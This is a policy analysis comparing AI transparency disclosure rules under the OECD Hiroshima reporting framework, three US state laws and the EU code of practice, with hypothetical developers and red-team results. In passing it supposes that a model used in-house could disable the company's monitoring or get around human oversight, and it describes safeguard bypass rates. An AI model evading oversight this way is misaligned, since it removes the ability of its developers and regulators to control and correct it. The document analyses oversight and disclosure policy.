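Because organisations tick boxes, the OECD can report how many use outside testers and whether the number rises the next year. The boxes also make omissions easier to interpret. If a company's essay under version 1 didn't mention outside testers, the company might have had none or might have left them out. An empty box beside "Independent third-party red teaming" is much stronger evidence that it had none.

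The boxes leave out nearly everything that distinguishes Birch from Alder: how long the testers had, what access they got, what they found and what the company did about it. No box covers the two weaknesses that Birch left open, which a customer would most want to know about. Birch could mention them under question 2.A, which lists independent testing among the evidence that might support a decision to deploy, but its report would be complete without them.

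The latest reports show a similar gap between naming a practice and explaining it. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) covers 31 reports filed between June and September, 26 of them from organisations that build or deploy agents. Of those 26, twenty reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Sixteen described how they manage those risks over a system's life, and only eight described risk assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model. Some of the others may have written short answers. Small companies can also give good answers, and one firm with fewer than ten employees explained that it examines each AI tool for "what it could do without human action".

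Tick-box answers also depend heavily on how the OECD words the options. Some questions combine two points but allow only one answer. Question 15, for example, asks whether an organisation publishes documentation on its systems and whether non-technical readers can understand it, so a company whose documentation is too technical for them has no accurate box to tick. The copyright options include training that makes "non-consumptive use" of data and preparing data through a "transformative" process. Both phrases belong to the argument that US copyright law permits AI training, so a company that ticks those boxes is stating its legal position more than describing a safeguard.

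Version 2.0 keeps written answers alongside most of its tick boxes. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026) explains that this lets readers see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. The combination is better than either format alone, provided that organisations put some effort into the written answers.

### Who promised to report and who did

At the launch in May, the OECD listed 56 organisations that had pledged to report under version 2.0. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for organisations preparing a report, gives the number as 57. By 19 November, 21 of the 56 had published a report.

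| | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Pledged and published a report by 19 November 2026 | 21, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Infosys |
| Pledged but had not published | 35, including Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando |
| Published without being on the pledge list | 14, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT |

Almost six months later, five in eight of the organisations that pledged had not published a report. The pledge had no deadline, so they haven't strictly broken it. The OECD had encouraged organisations to file by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis, but it now accepts reports until 15 January 2027. Mistral's absence matters most, because it is a large model developer and has never filed, whereas Amazon and SoftBank have reports from 2025.

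Organisations have still published more reports under version 2.0 (35) than in the whole of 2025 (25). Sixteen of the 35 came from organisations that had reported before and 19 from newcomers. Ten of the newcomers are French, including RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. No French organisation reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so encouragement from its government probably contributed as much to the growth as the new form did.

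No full analysis of the new reports has appeared yet, but OECD staff have published two early posts on the 31 reports that arrived from June to September. The OECD dates all 31 to 2 October, so those that arrived in June seem to have been published about three months later, even though organisations can submit at any time. If a company's models change several times a year, its report could describe an outdated system on the day it is published.

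## What the laws of three US states and the EU code require developers to disclose

A Hiroshima report describes a whole organisation once a year. The state laws and the EU code also require a document about each new model, due around the time of its release. New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California, so the three states require nearly the same things. Developers publish most of that information on their own websites. Signatories of the EU code send much more detail to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, and may publish less.

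### California's three documents

California's disclosure requirements are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of Senate Bill 53 that took effect in January 2026.

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Always on the company's website; the company reviews it at least once a year |
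| Transparency report | Every frontier developer, with more content from large ones | The public | By the time a new or substantially modified frontier model is released |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics:

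1. building national standards, international standards and industry practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards in response to those tests;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
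6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

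All ten concern catastrophic risk, which the law limits to events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A framework can therefore leave out discrimination, privacy and ordinary fraud.

### The company sets its own standard

The law requires a developer to set a threshold for dangerous abilities, but it lets the developer choose that threshold and doesn't require a frontier model to be safe by any particular measure. One company could decide that a model is dangerous if it gives untrained people any measurable help with a biological weapon, while another could decide that it is dangerous only if an untrained person using it does better than an expert. Both companies' frameworks would cover topic 2.

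Developers can also decide what to do when a model crosses the threshold. Some frameworks now make a pause depend on what competitors do, and California's law allows this.

The law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so breaking a published commitment violates state law and can lead to a fine, whereas the Seoul signatories faced no legal penalty for breaking a promise. The developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

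The obligation also gives lawyers a reason to make the promises vaguer. Compare two sentences that a company might put in its framework:

> We will not release a model above our biological threshold until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards for at least 30 days.

> We will consider external input, where appropriate, before releasing a model above our biological threshold.

The first is far more useful to the public. But the company breaks the law if it releases the model on day 29, while it's hard to imagine how it could violate the second.

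A company can also change a promise instead of breaking it, and it has 30 days to publish the new version. On a plain reading, it could drop the 30-day test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. Leaving the old text on its website in the meantime might count as a misleading statement, but the statute is unclear on this.

No Californian official can reject a framework for setting its thresholds too high, as long as it covers the ten topics and the company tells the truth about following it. A good reason to let companies set the standard is that methods for testing dangerous abilities change every few months, so a test fixed in a statute could be useless before the legislature met again. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies and criticise the weaker ones.

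### The transparency report

Every frontier developer publishes a basic report with seven items: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns risk, and most would appear on an ordinary product page.

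Large frontier developers must add summaries of four further matters:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far third-party evaluators were involved;
- whatever else they did to apply the framework to this model.

The summaries are the most valuable part of the report because they let readers check whether a company kept its framework's general promises for a particular model, such as a promise to use outside testing. The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. It encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice but doesn't require them.

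A system card that contains the required information counts as the transparency report, so a company doesn't have to write a separate document. Large developers that already published long system cards may therefore have had little to add. The law mainly stops them from releasing a model without a card or publishing the card weeks later.

The company can publish the report and the model together, which gives outsiders no time to respond before the release. It also has some control over when it must report again. A "substantially modified" model requires a new report, but under topic 6 the company's own framework explains how it decides what is substantial. A developer could make ten small updates over a year, judge each insubstantial, and end up with a very different model but only the original report.

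### Models that stay inside the company

A transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, so a model that no customer can use does not need one. New York's and Illinois's laws define deploying as making a model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for developing or evaluating it. But a company may use its best model for months to write code and run experiments before releasing it. During that time, the model could cause harm without any customer being involved, for example by disabling the company's monitoring.

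California therefore requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". These summaries are confidential. They are due every three months unless the developer writes to the office specifying another reasonable schedule.

The word "any" weakens this duty, because the company only has to summarise the assessments it makes, and the disclosure rule doesn't set how many it must make or how thorough they must be. But the company's framework has to describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, so a company that did no assessments would probably be breaking its own framework. A company whose framework promised one assessment a year could still send the office very little in the other three quarters.

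### What New York changes

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which applies from 1 January 2027, covers the same ten topics as California's law and requires the same transparency report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary, calls the two states' frameworks and reports identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a framework that describes how a company "approaches" the ten topics, whereas New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the company "handles" them.

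New York's requirement for detail could matter, because a vague sentence about considering external input "where appropriate" would be hard to defend as a detailed description. But the Act doesn't say how much detail is enough, and the requirement applies only to the framework. The summaries of test results in the transparency report can be as short in New York as in California.

A more important difference is that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, can write regulations. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The Act gives three examples:

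- information about what happened after a critical safety incident;
- plans and protocols for sharing information;
- sending frameworks to the office as well as publishing them.

New York's Act standardises little, although the legislature found that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". The Act lists topics but contains no form, common risk scale or required tests, so two companies can cover the same topic in ways that nobody can compare. The office could use its rulemaking power to supply a template, which is probably the best chance of getting comparable reports under the state laws.

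New York also requires a disclosure statement. From January, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed one and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its owners, but no safety information. A private company must name anyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of at least 50%, and few have a shareholder that large, so many will have no owners to name.

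The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the office had opened registration by mid-November.

New York has slightly more control than California over the confidential summaries of internal use. A developer needs the New York office's agreement to submit them on a schedule other than every three months, whereas in California it only has to give notice. The New York office can share the summaries with other public bodies, but the public can't obtain them through freedom of information requests.

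### Illinois, and what starts when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also includes the ten topics, the transparency report and the summaries of internal use, which go to the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Its biggest addition is a yearly independent audit. It also requires companies to make a disclosure statement like New York's and renew it every year.

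A smaller new requirement is that large developers must provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". If companies used the same labels for the same tests, a researcher could collect every company's results automatically. But the Act doesn't specify a format or labels, and a machine-readable summary can still be vague.

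Law firms agree that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but they differ in how they describe what starts in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says that "many substantive compliance obligations" begin that year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the framework, transparency reports and incident reports in one sentence after the words "beginning January 1, 2028". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit.

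The statute supports Morrison Foerster's version:

| Duty in Illinois | Start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | The Act gives this date |
| Transparency reports | 1 January 2027 | No date of their own, so they start with the Act |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | 1 January 2027 | The same |
| Incident reports | 1 January 2027 | The same |
| Frontier AI framework | 1 January 2028 | The Act gives this date |
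| Independent audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as large, if later | The Act gives this date |

The 2028 date at the start of section 10's first subsection is part of the sentence about the framework and does not govern the whole section. If it did, the legislature would not have needed to repeat it in the subsection on audits. Confusion about the date probably comes from the layout, because section 10 also covers the transparency reports, the audit and the internal-use summaries.

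In 2027, a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but Illinois won't require a framework until 2028. This shouldn't leave a gap in practice, because the Act defines a framework as any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and large frontier developers doing business in California already have to publish one. A company with such a document can't easily argue that it has nothing to summarise.

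### What signatories of the EU code send to the AI Office

The EU code has a chapter on safety and security for developers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory has to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. Like its Californian counterpart, this document sets out the company's own risk tiers and safeguards, but it also contains several things that no state law requires:

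- a justification for the criteria the company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable;
- the safeguards it would need at each tier of risk;
- an estimate of when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached so far;
- whether input from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions to go ahead with a model, and how.

The third item is unusual because it concerns models that don't exist yet. If a company expects its models to reach a new tier of biological risk within nine months, the AI Office can start preparing now. The company may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain its assumptions.

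The company must approve its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It must assess the framework at least every 12 months and record any failures to follow it. Each update must include a changelog describing "how and why" the framework changed. Zhu's criticism that companies need not list their changes therefore fits the state laws better than the EU code, under which the AI Office should learn what changed, although the public may not.

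The EU code also covers a broader range of risks than the US state laws. Much like those laws, it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control and large cyberattacks. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

Like California's law, the code doesn't set a fixed level of acceptable risk, but it does require a reasoned argument. If a company finds that a model's risks are unacceptable by its own criteria, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. A company in California can adopt the same rule but is not required to.

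### The model report

The second main document is the model report, which a signatory gives the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text of the code, lists the contents. They include:

- a general description of the model's design, training method and data;
- the principles the developer wants the model to follow, and the standing instructions it gives the model;
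- a detailed argument for why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins and the conditions under which the argument would fail;
- all the test results that help to explain the model's systemic risks, with the methods and scoring;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- a description of every safety measure and its limitations;
- available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
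- a general account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples are an especially good idea because they let an official see how the model went wrong on a test. A score of 40% might mean that it failed most questions completely, or that it got nearly everything right but made a small error in each answer. Because the samples are random, the company can't choose five reassuring ones. The AI Office can also ask for more.

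A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. Until then, it must supply an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and describing any major changes in the wider risk landscape. For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a better one is due in less than a month, or the model is similarly safe to one whose risks the company has already assessed.

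This detail is useful only if the AI Office can read and challenge it. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the code's text, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. They wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the EU's compute threshold, requiring hundreds of reports unless the Commission narrowed the rules.

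### Documentation for other companies

A separate chapter of the code deals with model documentation and applies to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. Signatories fill in a Model Documentation Form, which AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, presents as an easy way to meet the AI Act's documentation rules. The form marks each item with its intended recipients. There are three kinds:

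| Recipient | How it gets the information |
|---|---|
| Companies building on the model | The model developer provides what they need to integrate it |
| The AI Office | On request |
| National authorities | Through a request by the AI Office, and only when their supervisory work strictly requires it |

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* calls companies that build on a developer's model "downstream providers". Dogwood, the hypothetical 30-person firm that builds on Alder's model, should therefore receive information such as what the model can do, what inputs it accepts and how to connect it to other software. Under the annexes of the AI Act, only the authorities receive some items, including how much compute and energy the training used. An official in Brussels can therefore get the compute figure from the developer, while readers of a Californian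 transparency report can't see it.

The form mostly describes the model and how to use it. The safety and security chapter covers evidence on systemic risk, so Dogwood doesn't get the results of tests for dangerous capabilities through the form.

### What the public sees, and what small firms can leave out

The EU code has much weaker publication requirements. Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A model report's summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories don't have to publish one for a model that meets the code's criteria for being similarly safe to an earlier model, or safer.

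The code doesn't say who decides whether publication is necessary, so presumably the company decides first. The condition is loose enough that a company could avoid publishing by arguing that the AI Office already has everything it needs to assess the risk. A critic could reply that outside researchers often find faults that developers and officials miss, which makes publication necessary in nearly every case. The critic has the better argument, but would need the AI Office to accept it.

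Reports published under California's law partly fill this gap, because people in the EU can also read them on the companies' websites. But this helps only with developers that the state laws cover. Cedar, the hypothetical company whose model is below the US compute threshold, has to send a full model report to the AI Office, but the code may not require it to publish anything.

The EU code sets lighter requirements for signatories that are small and medium-sized enterprises or "small mid-caps", a slightly larger group. They can give less detail in the model report, as far as their limited size and capacity make that necessary. They may also make one board member responsible for overseeing systemic risk instead of a committee, and have the board periodically review the company's risk processes instead of maintaining an internal audit function.

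The states give smaller companies much more relief than the EU does, since a developer like Birch doesn't have to write a framework or risk summaries. The EU's approach makes more sense, because Birch can surely disclose what its tests found, even though it may not have the staff to write a 200-page report.

### Redaction

In the three states, a developer may black out parts of the documents it publishes if this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe "the character and justification" of what it removed and keep the original for five years. A proper notice might read:

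> We have removed the names of two viruses and one laboratory method from this section, because they would help someone repeat the experiment.

Readers can use the developer's explanation to see what kind of information is missing and judge the reason for withholding it. The developer can be less specific if a full explanation would reveal the secret. Trade secrecy is the reason most open to abuse, since a company could say that almost any detail of its testing would help a competitor.

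A larger weakness of the redaction rule is that it applies only when a company redacts information in a document, and the risk section of a transparency report is just a summary. A company can leave an awkward number out of the summary without redacting anything, so it doesn't have to mention or explain the omission, which also draws less attention than a redaction would. The rule therefore does more to show when companies withhold parts of their frameworks than when they withhold test results.

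California's disclosure section doesn't require companies to send the unredacted versions to anyone. New York's office could use regulation to ask for frameworks. In Illinois, auditors will be able to see the unredacted versions starting in 2028.

Under the EU code, developers must give the AI Office their framework unredacted, and they may redact a model report only where national security laws require it. Officials must keep what they receive confidential. In the public summaries, developers may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require a notice saying what they removed, whereas a reader in California may know that something is missing.

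### One test result under each set of rules

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue, wants to know whether its new model could help people make a biological weapon. It recruits 100 volunteers with no training in biology and asks them to plan a difficult laboratory task. Half use the model with its safeguards switched off, and half use only a search engine. The model group averages 56 out of 100, and the search group averages 30. Experts score 62.

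Under Alder's framework, a lead of 20 points or more counts as dangerous. The lead is 26 points, so Alder adds safeguards. An outside firm then makes 500 attempts to get the forbidden help and succeeds four times (0.8%). Alder runs the tests in March, uses the model in-house from then on, and releases it in June.

Between March and June, the public has no right to learn any of this, but officials in the three states might. If Alder has assessed whether its own use of the model could lead to a catastrophe, for example if an employee misused the version without safeguards, it has to send them a summary. The summary might include the test result, but it wouldn't have to if Alder considered only the risk from future customers.

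In June Alder publishes its transparency report, which could contain this:

> We tested whether the model could help untrained people create biological weapons. It crossed the threshold in our framework, so we added safeguards. An outside firm tested the safeguards and rarely got past them.

This statement probably satisfies all three states' laws, because it is true and summarises the assessment, the result and the role of outsiders. Alder couldn't write that the model had stayed below its threshold, because that would be a false statement about catastrophic risk. But readers don't learn that untrained people came within six points of experts, or what rate "rarely" refers to. Alder may choose to publish the numbers in a long system card, which the laws encourage.

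The AI Office gets much more:

| Reader | What it would learn about Alder's test |
|---|---|
| The public, through the state laws | That the model crossed the threshold, that Alder added safeguards and that outsiders tested them |
| State officials | The same, plus a confidential summary if Alder assessed the risk of using the model in-house |
| An auditor in Illinois, from 2028 | Whatever materials it reasonably needs to check compliance, including unredacted versions of published documents |
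| The AI Office | The three scores, the 0.8%, how Alder ran and marked the test, at least five random samples, and Alder's argument for releasing the model |
| The public, through the EU code | A high-level description, if Alder has to publish a summary |
| Dogwood | Only what the public learns, unless its contract with Alder provides for more |

Dogwood's position is the least satisfactory. If it is building a biology tutor for schools, it could use the 0.8% figure and some idea of how the four attempts succeeded to decide whether its own product needs extra filters. Alder would have good reason to keep the successful methods out of a public document. It could share them with a customer under a confidentiality agreement, but none of these rules requires it to.

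Suppose that in September a researcher finds a new trick that gets past the safeguards in 100 of 500 attempts, or 20%. This materially undermines Alder's argument that the risk was acceptable, so the EU code requires Alder to update its model report within a reasonable time and give the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The state laws require a new transparency report only when Alder deploys a new or substantially modified model. Until then, the June report can stay on Alder's website with its claim that outsiders got past the safeguards "only rarely". That was true of the June test, but a court would have to decide whether leaving the claim there in September misleads the public.

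If Birch had obtained the same results, its transparency report could have listed the release date, the languages and the other basic facts without mentioning the test. Cedar wouldn't have needed to publish a transparency report. Both would have had to give the results to the AI Office, though Birch might have been able to give less detail.

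## Who the reports are written for and what the first round gave those readers

Under the EU code, developers send model reports to the AI Office, whose staff know why they are reading them. Hiroshima reports go on a public website, and the companies that filed in the first round had to guess who would read them. The framework's stated aims were to make risk measures comparable and to spread good practice, but these aims did not specify who would compare the measures or why.

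### The readers and their decisions

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that a company should first work out who its readers are and what they have to decide. Both have spent decades on sustainability reporting, in which companies disclose things like their effect on the climate. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted its own disclosure recommendations and is one of Allison-Hope's clients. The table adds three kinds of reader that Bogen and colleagues discuss: business customers, other developers and a company's own staff.

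| Reader | Decision | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Which supplier to choose, and what to put in the contract | Test results, known limitations, how the supplier handles incidents |
| Governments | Whether new rules are necessary, and where to enforce existing ones | Practices across the industry, in a form that allows comparison between years |
| Researchers | Which risks and safeguards to study | Methods and results in enough detail to check |
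| Civil society groups | Which companies and practices to campaign about | Effects on people, and what the company does about them |
| Investors | Whether to put money into the company | The main risks to the business, and who is responsible for them |
| Other developers | Which practices to copy | How a practice works and whether it succeeded |
| The company's own staff | Which gaps to close, and who should do it | A frank account of current weaknesses |

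One document can't serve all these readers well. A benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer but means little to most investors. Readers also want to know about different things. A researcher may be studying a model, while a bank is buying a product and an investor is buying part of a company. Staff need to know about weaknesses that the company's lawyers would cut from any public report.

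Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Reports have a narrower audience. They describe real cases of misuse so that governments, security teams and other developers can spot similar ones. According to Allison-Hope and Wallace, the September 2026 report described a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. This detail is more useful to a security team than to someone choosing a chatbot for a shop, who probably can't act on it.

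Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, asked companies in the first Hiroshima round who they had been writing for. The answers fell into five groups:

- international bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, to show that the company follows emerging global norms;
- governments and regulators, to gain their trust and influence future rules;
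- business customers and technical partners, to clarify contracts and who is responsible for which risks;
- the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs, to build trust in the brand;
- employees, so that departments share an understanding of how the company governs AI.

The list leaves out researchers and includes civil society groups only as part of the general public. These are the readers most likely to test a company's claims, so the failure to list them separately may help explain why the reports contained so little that anyone could test. The list does include governments, but an official deciding whether a rule is necessary wants different information from what a company would publish in the hope of influencing that rule.

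Investors could become a more important audience for the reports. One interviewee said companies would have a strong reason to report if shareholders and large investment funds came to value them. At the time, many people inside the companies did not understand the framework's significance either.

### Three studies of the first round

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025). Their study can show what organisations claim to do but not whether they do it. The OECD also runs the framework, so it was assessing the results of its own questionnaire.

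Ema and colleagues, who work at three Japanese universities, interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants in April and May 2025. Seven were Japanese companies, including SoftBank and NEC, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The researchers spent 30 to 45 minutes with each company, mostly talking to the people who had drafted its report. The interviewees spoke anonymously and for themselves rather than their employers. In June most of them met Japanese officials and academics at the University of Tokyo to discuss the findings.

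The eight participants that did not give interviews included Anthropic, AI21 and Fayston Preparatory School, so the results mostly reflect the views of big companies. Some companies also shared an interview session, which may have made them less candid about their difficulties.

Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, published the broadest study in January 2026. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed designers of the framework, people in civil society and staff at major developers and deployers. Most survey questions were open-ended. Unlike the other two studies, this one included people whose organisations had not filed a report.

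The researchers recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers do not represent the AI field as a whole. Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. But the researchers criticise large developers for vague reporting, so there is little sign that these links softened the study.

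### What readers could learn

Taken together, the reports gave governments a rough picture of the industry. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of its study, lists these among the main findings:

- many organisations used red teaming or AI tools to test their systems;
- developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards;
- most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only some larger firms were trying out watermarks (hidden signals that identify AI-generated content) and similar tools;
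- organisations often worked with universities and governments, but less with civil society.

An official drafting a rule on AI-generated content could use the third finding. It suggests that requiring companies to tell users about AI would mostly confirm what these companies already did, while requiring watermarks would make many of them adopt new technology. However, these companies were volunteers, and others may do less.

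Business customers got less from the first round. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD analysis, found that companies selling to consumers often publish documents such as model cards, while those selling to other businesses often give the information to clients privately. A business customer may therefore learn most about a supplier after negotiations have started, though a public report would have been more useful earlier, when the customer was drawing up a shortlist.

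The round also covered a small and uneven group. Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied, nine were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen were large, three were medium-sized and three were micro-enterprises with fewer than ten employees. None had between 10 and 49 employees.

About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Since the respondents belonged to AI mailing lists and professional networks, awareness was probably lower among ordinary businesses that buy AI. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework filed a report. Meta and Mistral, which helped shape the questionnaire, did not answer it.

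### Why the reports were hard to compare

Thirteen of the 24 reports described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one mainly covered specific models. Two reports picked at random would have had only a 45% chance of sharing the same scope. Eight organisations wrote primarily as developers and six as deployers, while the other ten mixed the two roles or did something else. Length also varied, with one report running to 9 pages and another to 60.

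Suppose a bank is choosing between two companies that offer customer-service chatbots. Asked how it identifies risks, one company writes that its engineers test each model for harmful output before release. The other writes that an ethics committee reviews all its AI projects. Both answers are reasonable, but the bank can't tell whether the first company has a committee or whether the second does any testing. Version 2.0's tick boxes were partly a response to this problem.

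Links also made the reports harder to compare. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, and some companies gave a link instead of an answer. If a company later edits the linked page, its answer changes too, and a reader in 2027 may not be able to find out what the company said in 2025.

Ema and colleagues found that companies used even common words such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency" in different senses, and proposed a shared glossary. A telecoms company might use "safety" to mean that its service keeps working, while a frontier developer might mean that its model won't help with a biological weapon.

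The kind of company also affected what it wrote. Bogen and colleagues describe several patterns:

- Some developers of foundation models described their policies at length but were vague about how they worked in practice. Others gave short answers and linked to their own publications.
- Enterprise technology companies wrote detailed technical reports about their safety teams and testing.
- Telecoms operators and IT services firms described their ordinary risk management, with little about risks specific to AI.
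- Smaller developers often explained their testing well but said little about governance, and some reports read partly like advertising.

The first pattern is the most worrying, because the developers of the most capable models have the most to explain and the most staff to explain it. A common questionnaire should save readers from searching each company's website for the answer to the same question. A frontier developer could reply that its system cards already contain hundreds of pages of evidence, so repeating them would waste time. That is fair for a reader who wants to study one model, but a reader comparing ten companies would still have to do that search.

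### Why few reports contained measurements

Many companies described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, test scores or other figures that would show how well these worked. A reader might not learn whether the testing had ever found dangerous behaviour. The companies also often failed to distinguish current practices from those they were planning or trying out.

Much of the fault lay with the questionnaire. Many questions asked whether an organisation did something, so a company could answer truthfully by saying yes and naming the policy. On privacy, for example, companies generally wrote that they had policies and practices, but gave few details of how they disguised personal information in training data or stopped a model from revealing what users had typed. The framework was meant to record approaches, and did not ask companies to show that these worked.

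Companies also have reasons to withhold results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that good results on abilities help sell a model, whereas results on risks could expose a company to lawsuits. A company that publishes a 4% failure rate may also look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor's product fails 10% of the time. This is a good reason to ask every company for the same figure.

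Choosing that figure would be harder than it sounds. If outsiders get past one model's safeguards in 2% of attempts and another's in 5%, the first model may be safer, or its testers may have been less skilled or had two days instead of two months. The figures would be useful only with a description of the test, and different products would need different tests. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measures but don't specify a set that would suit both a frontier developer and a telecoms operator.

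### What the loose format achieved

The most serious criticism is that nobody had explained how the reports would make AI safer. A customer might notice a weakness in a company's published practices and choose another supplier, leading the company to improve. In the first round this could easily fail to happen, because many customers didn't know the reports existed and those who did would have struggled to compare them. Bogen and colleagues warn that both readers and companies may come to see reporting as "one more compliance effort or public relations exercise".

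Defenders of the format point to the variety of organisations it attracted. The framework's broad idea of "advanced AI systems" let in companies that work with small language models or connect a model to a collection of documents so it can look up answers. Some interviewees also thought the broad wording would help the framework keep up with new technology such as AI agents.

But the open questions also put some organisations off. Deciding what to include took time that small firms often lacked, and some specialised companies assumed that the framework was only for developers of foundation models. No one offered a structured form alongside the open one in 2025, so the studies can't show whether the open form attracted more organisations than it deterred. Version 2.0, which uses a more structured form, has since drawn more reports. There are other likely reasons for the growth, so it is only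 weak evidence that structure does little harm.

The internal benefits that companies reported to the OECD, such as improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff, are a better argument for the first round. The amount of work varied a lot, as some companies mainly reorganised information that was already public while others had to collect new data. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to all the departments involved.

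This benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from companies that chose to take part and finished. None of the three studies measured whether a company changed its practices as a result. A company could also get much of the benefit from a questionnaire it never published, though departments probably take questions more seriously when customers can read the answers. Still, better communication between a supplier's departments helps customers only indirectly, and they also need to know what the supplier does.

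### Naming the reader, or writing in layers

Ema and colleagues proposed that each organisation should state its main audience at the top of its report. They did not want a different questionnaire for each audience, because that would make the framework less flexible and coherent. The *HAIP Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2026), their later guide, includes a worksheet that organisations can fill in from documents they already have.

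Saying who a report is for takes almost no effort and would explain some of the differences between reports. It would also give companies an easy excuse for leaving things out. A developer could say its report was for the general public and omit its test results on the grounds that the public wouldn't understand them.

Bogen and colleagues also want companies to name their main readers, but they suggest writing in layers, with a plain summary for most people and a technical annex for experts. For example, a summary might contain this:

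> Outside testers try to get past our safeguards before every major release. We fix the most serious problems they find before we launch.

The annex would add the details that tick boxes leave out, such as how often the testers succeeded and which problems remained. A shop owner could read only the summary, while a bank's security team could go straight to the annex.

Layers are the better proposal because a company can't use one group of readers as a reason to withhold information from another. The layers could also have different timetables. The governance summary might need only a yearly update, while the annex could change after a major new model or a serious incident. Bogen and colleagues suggest tying updates to events like these, and some Tokyo interviewees also doubted that a yearly update was right.

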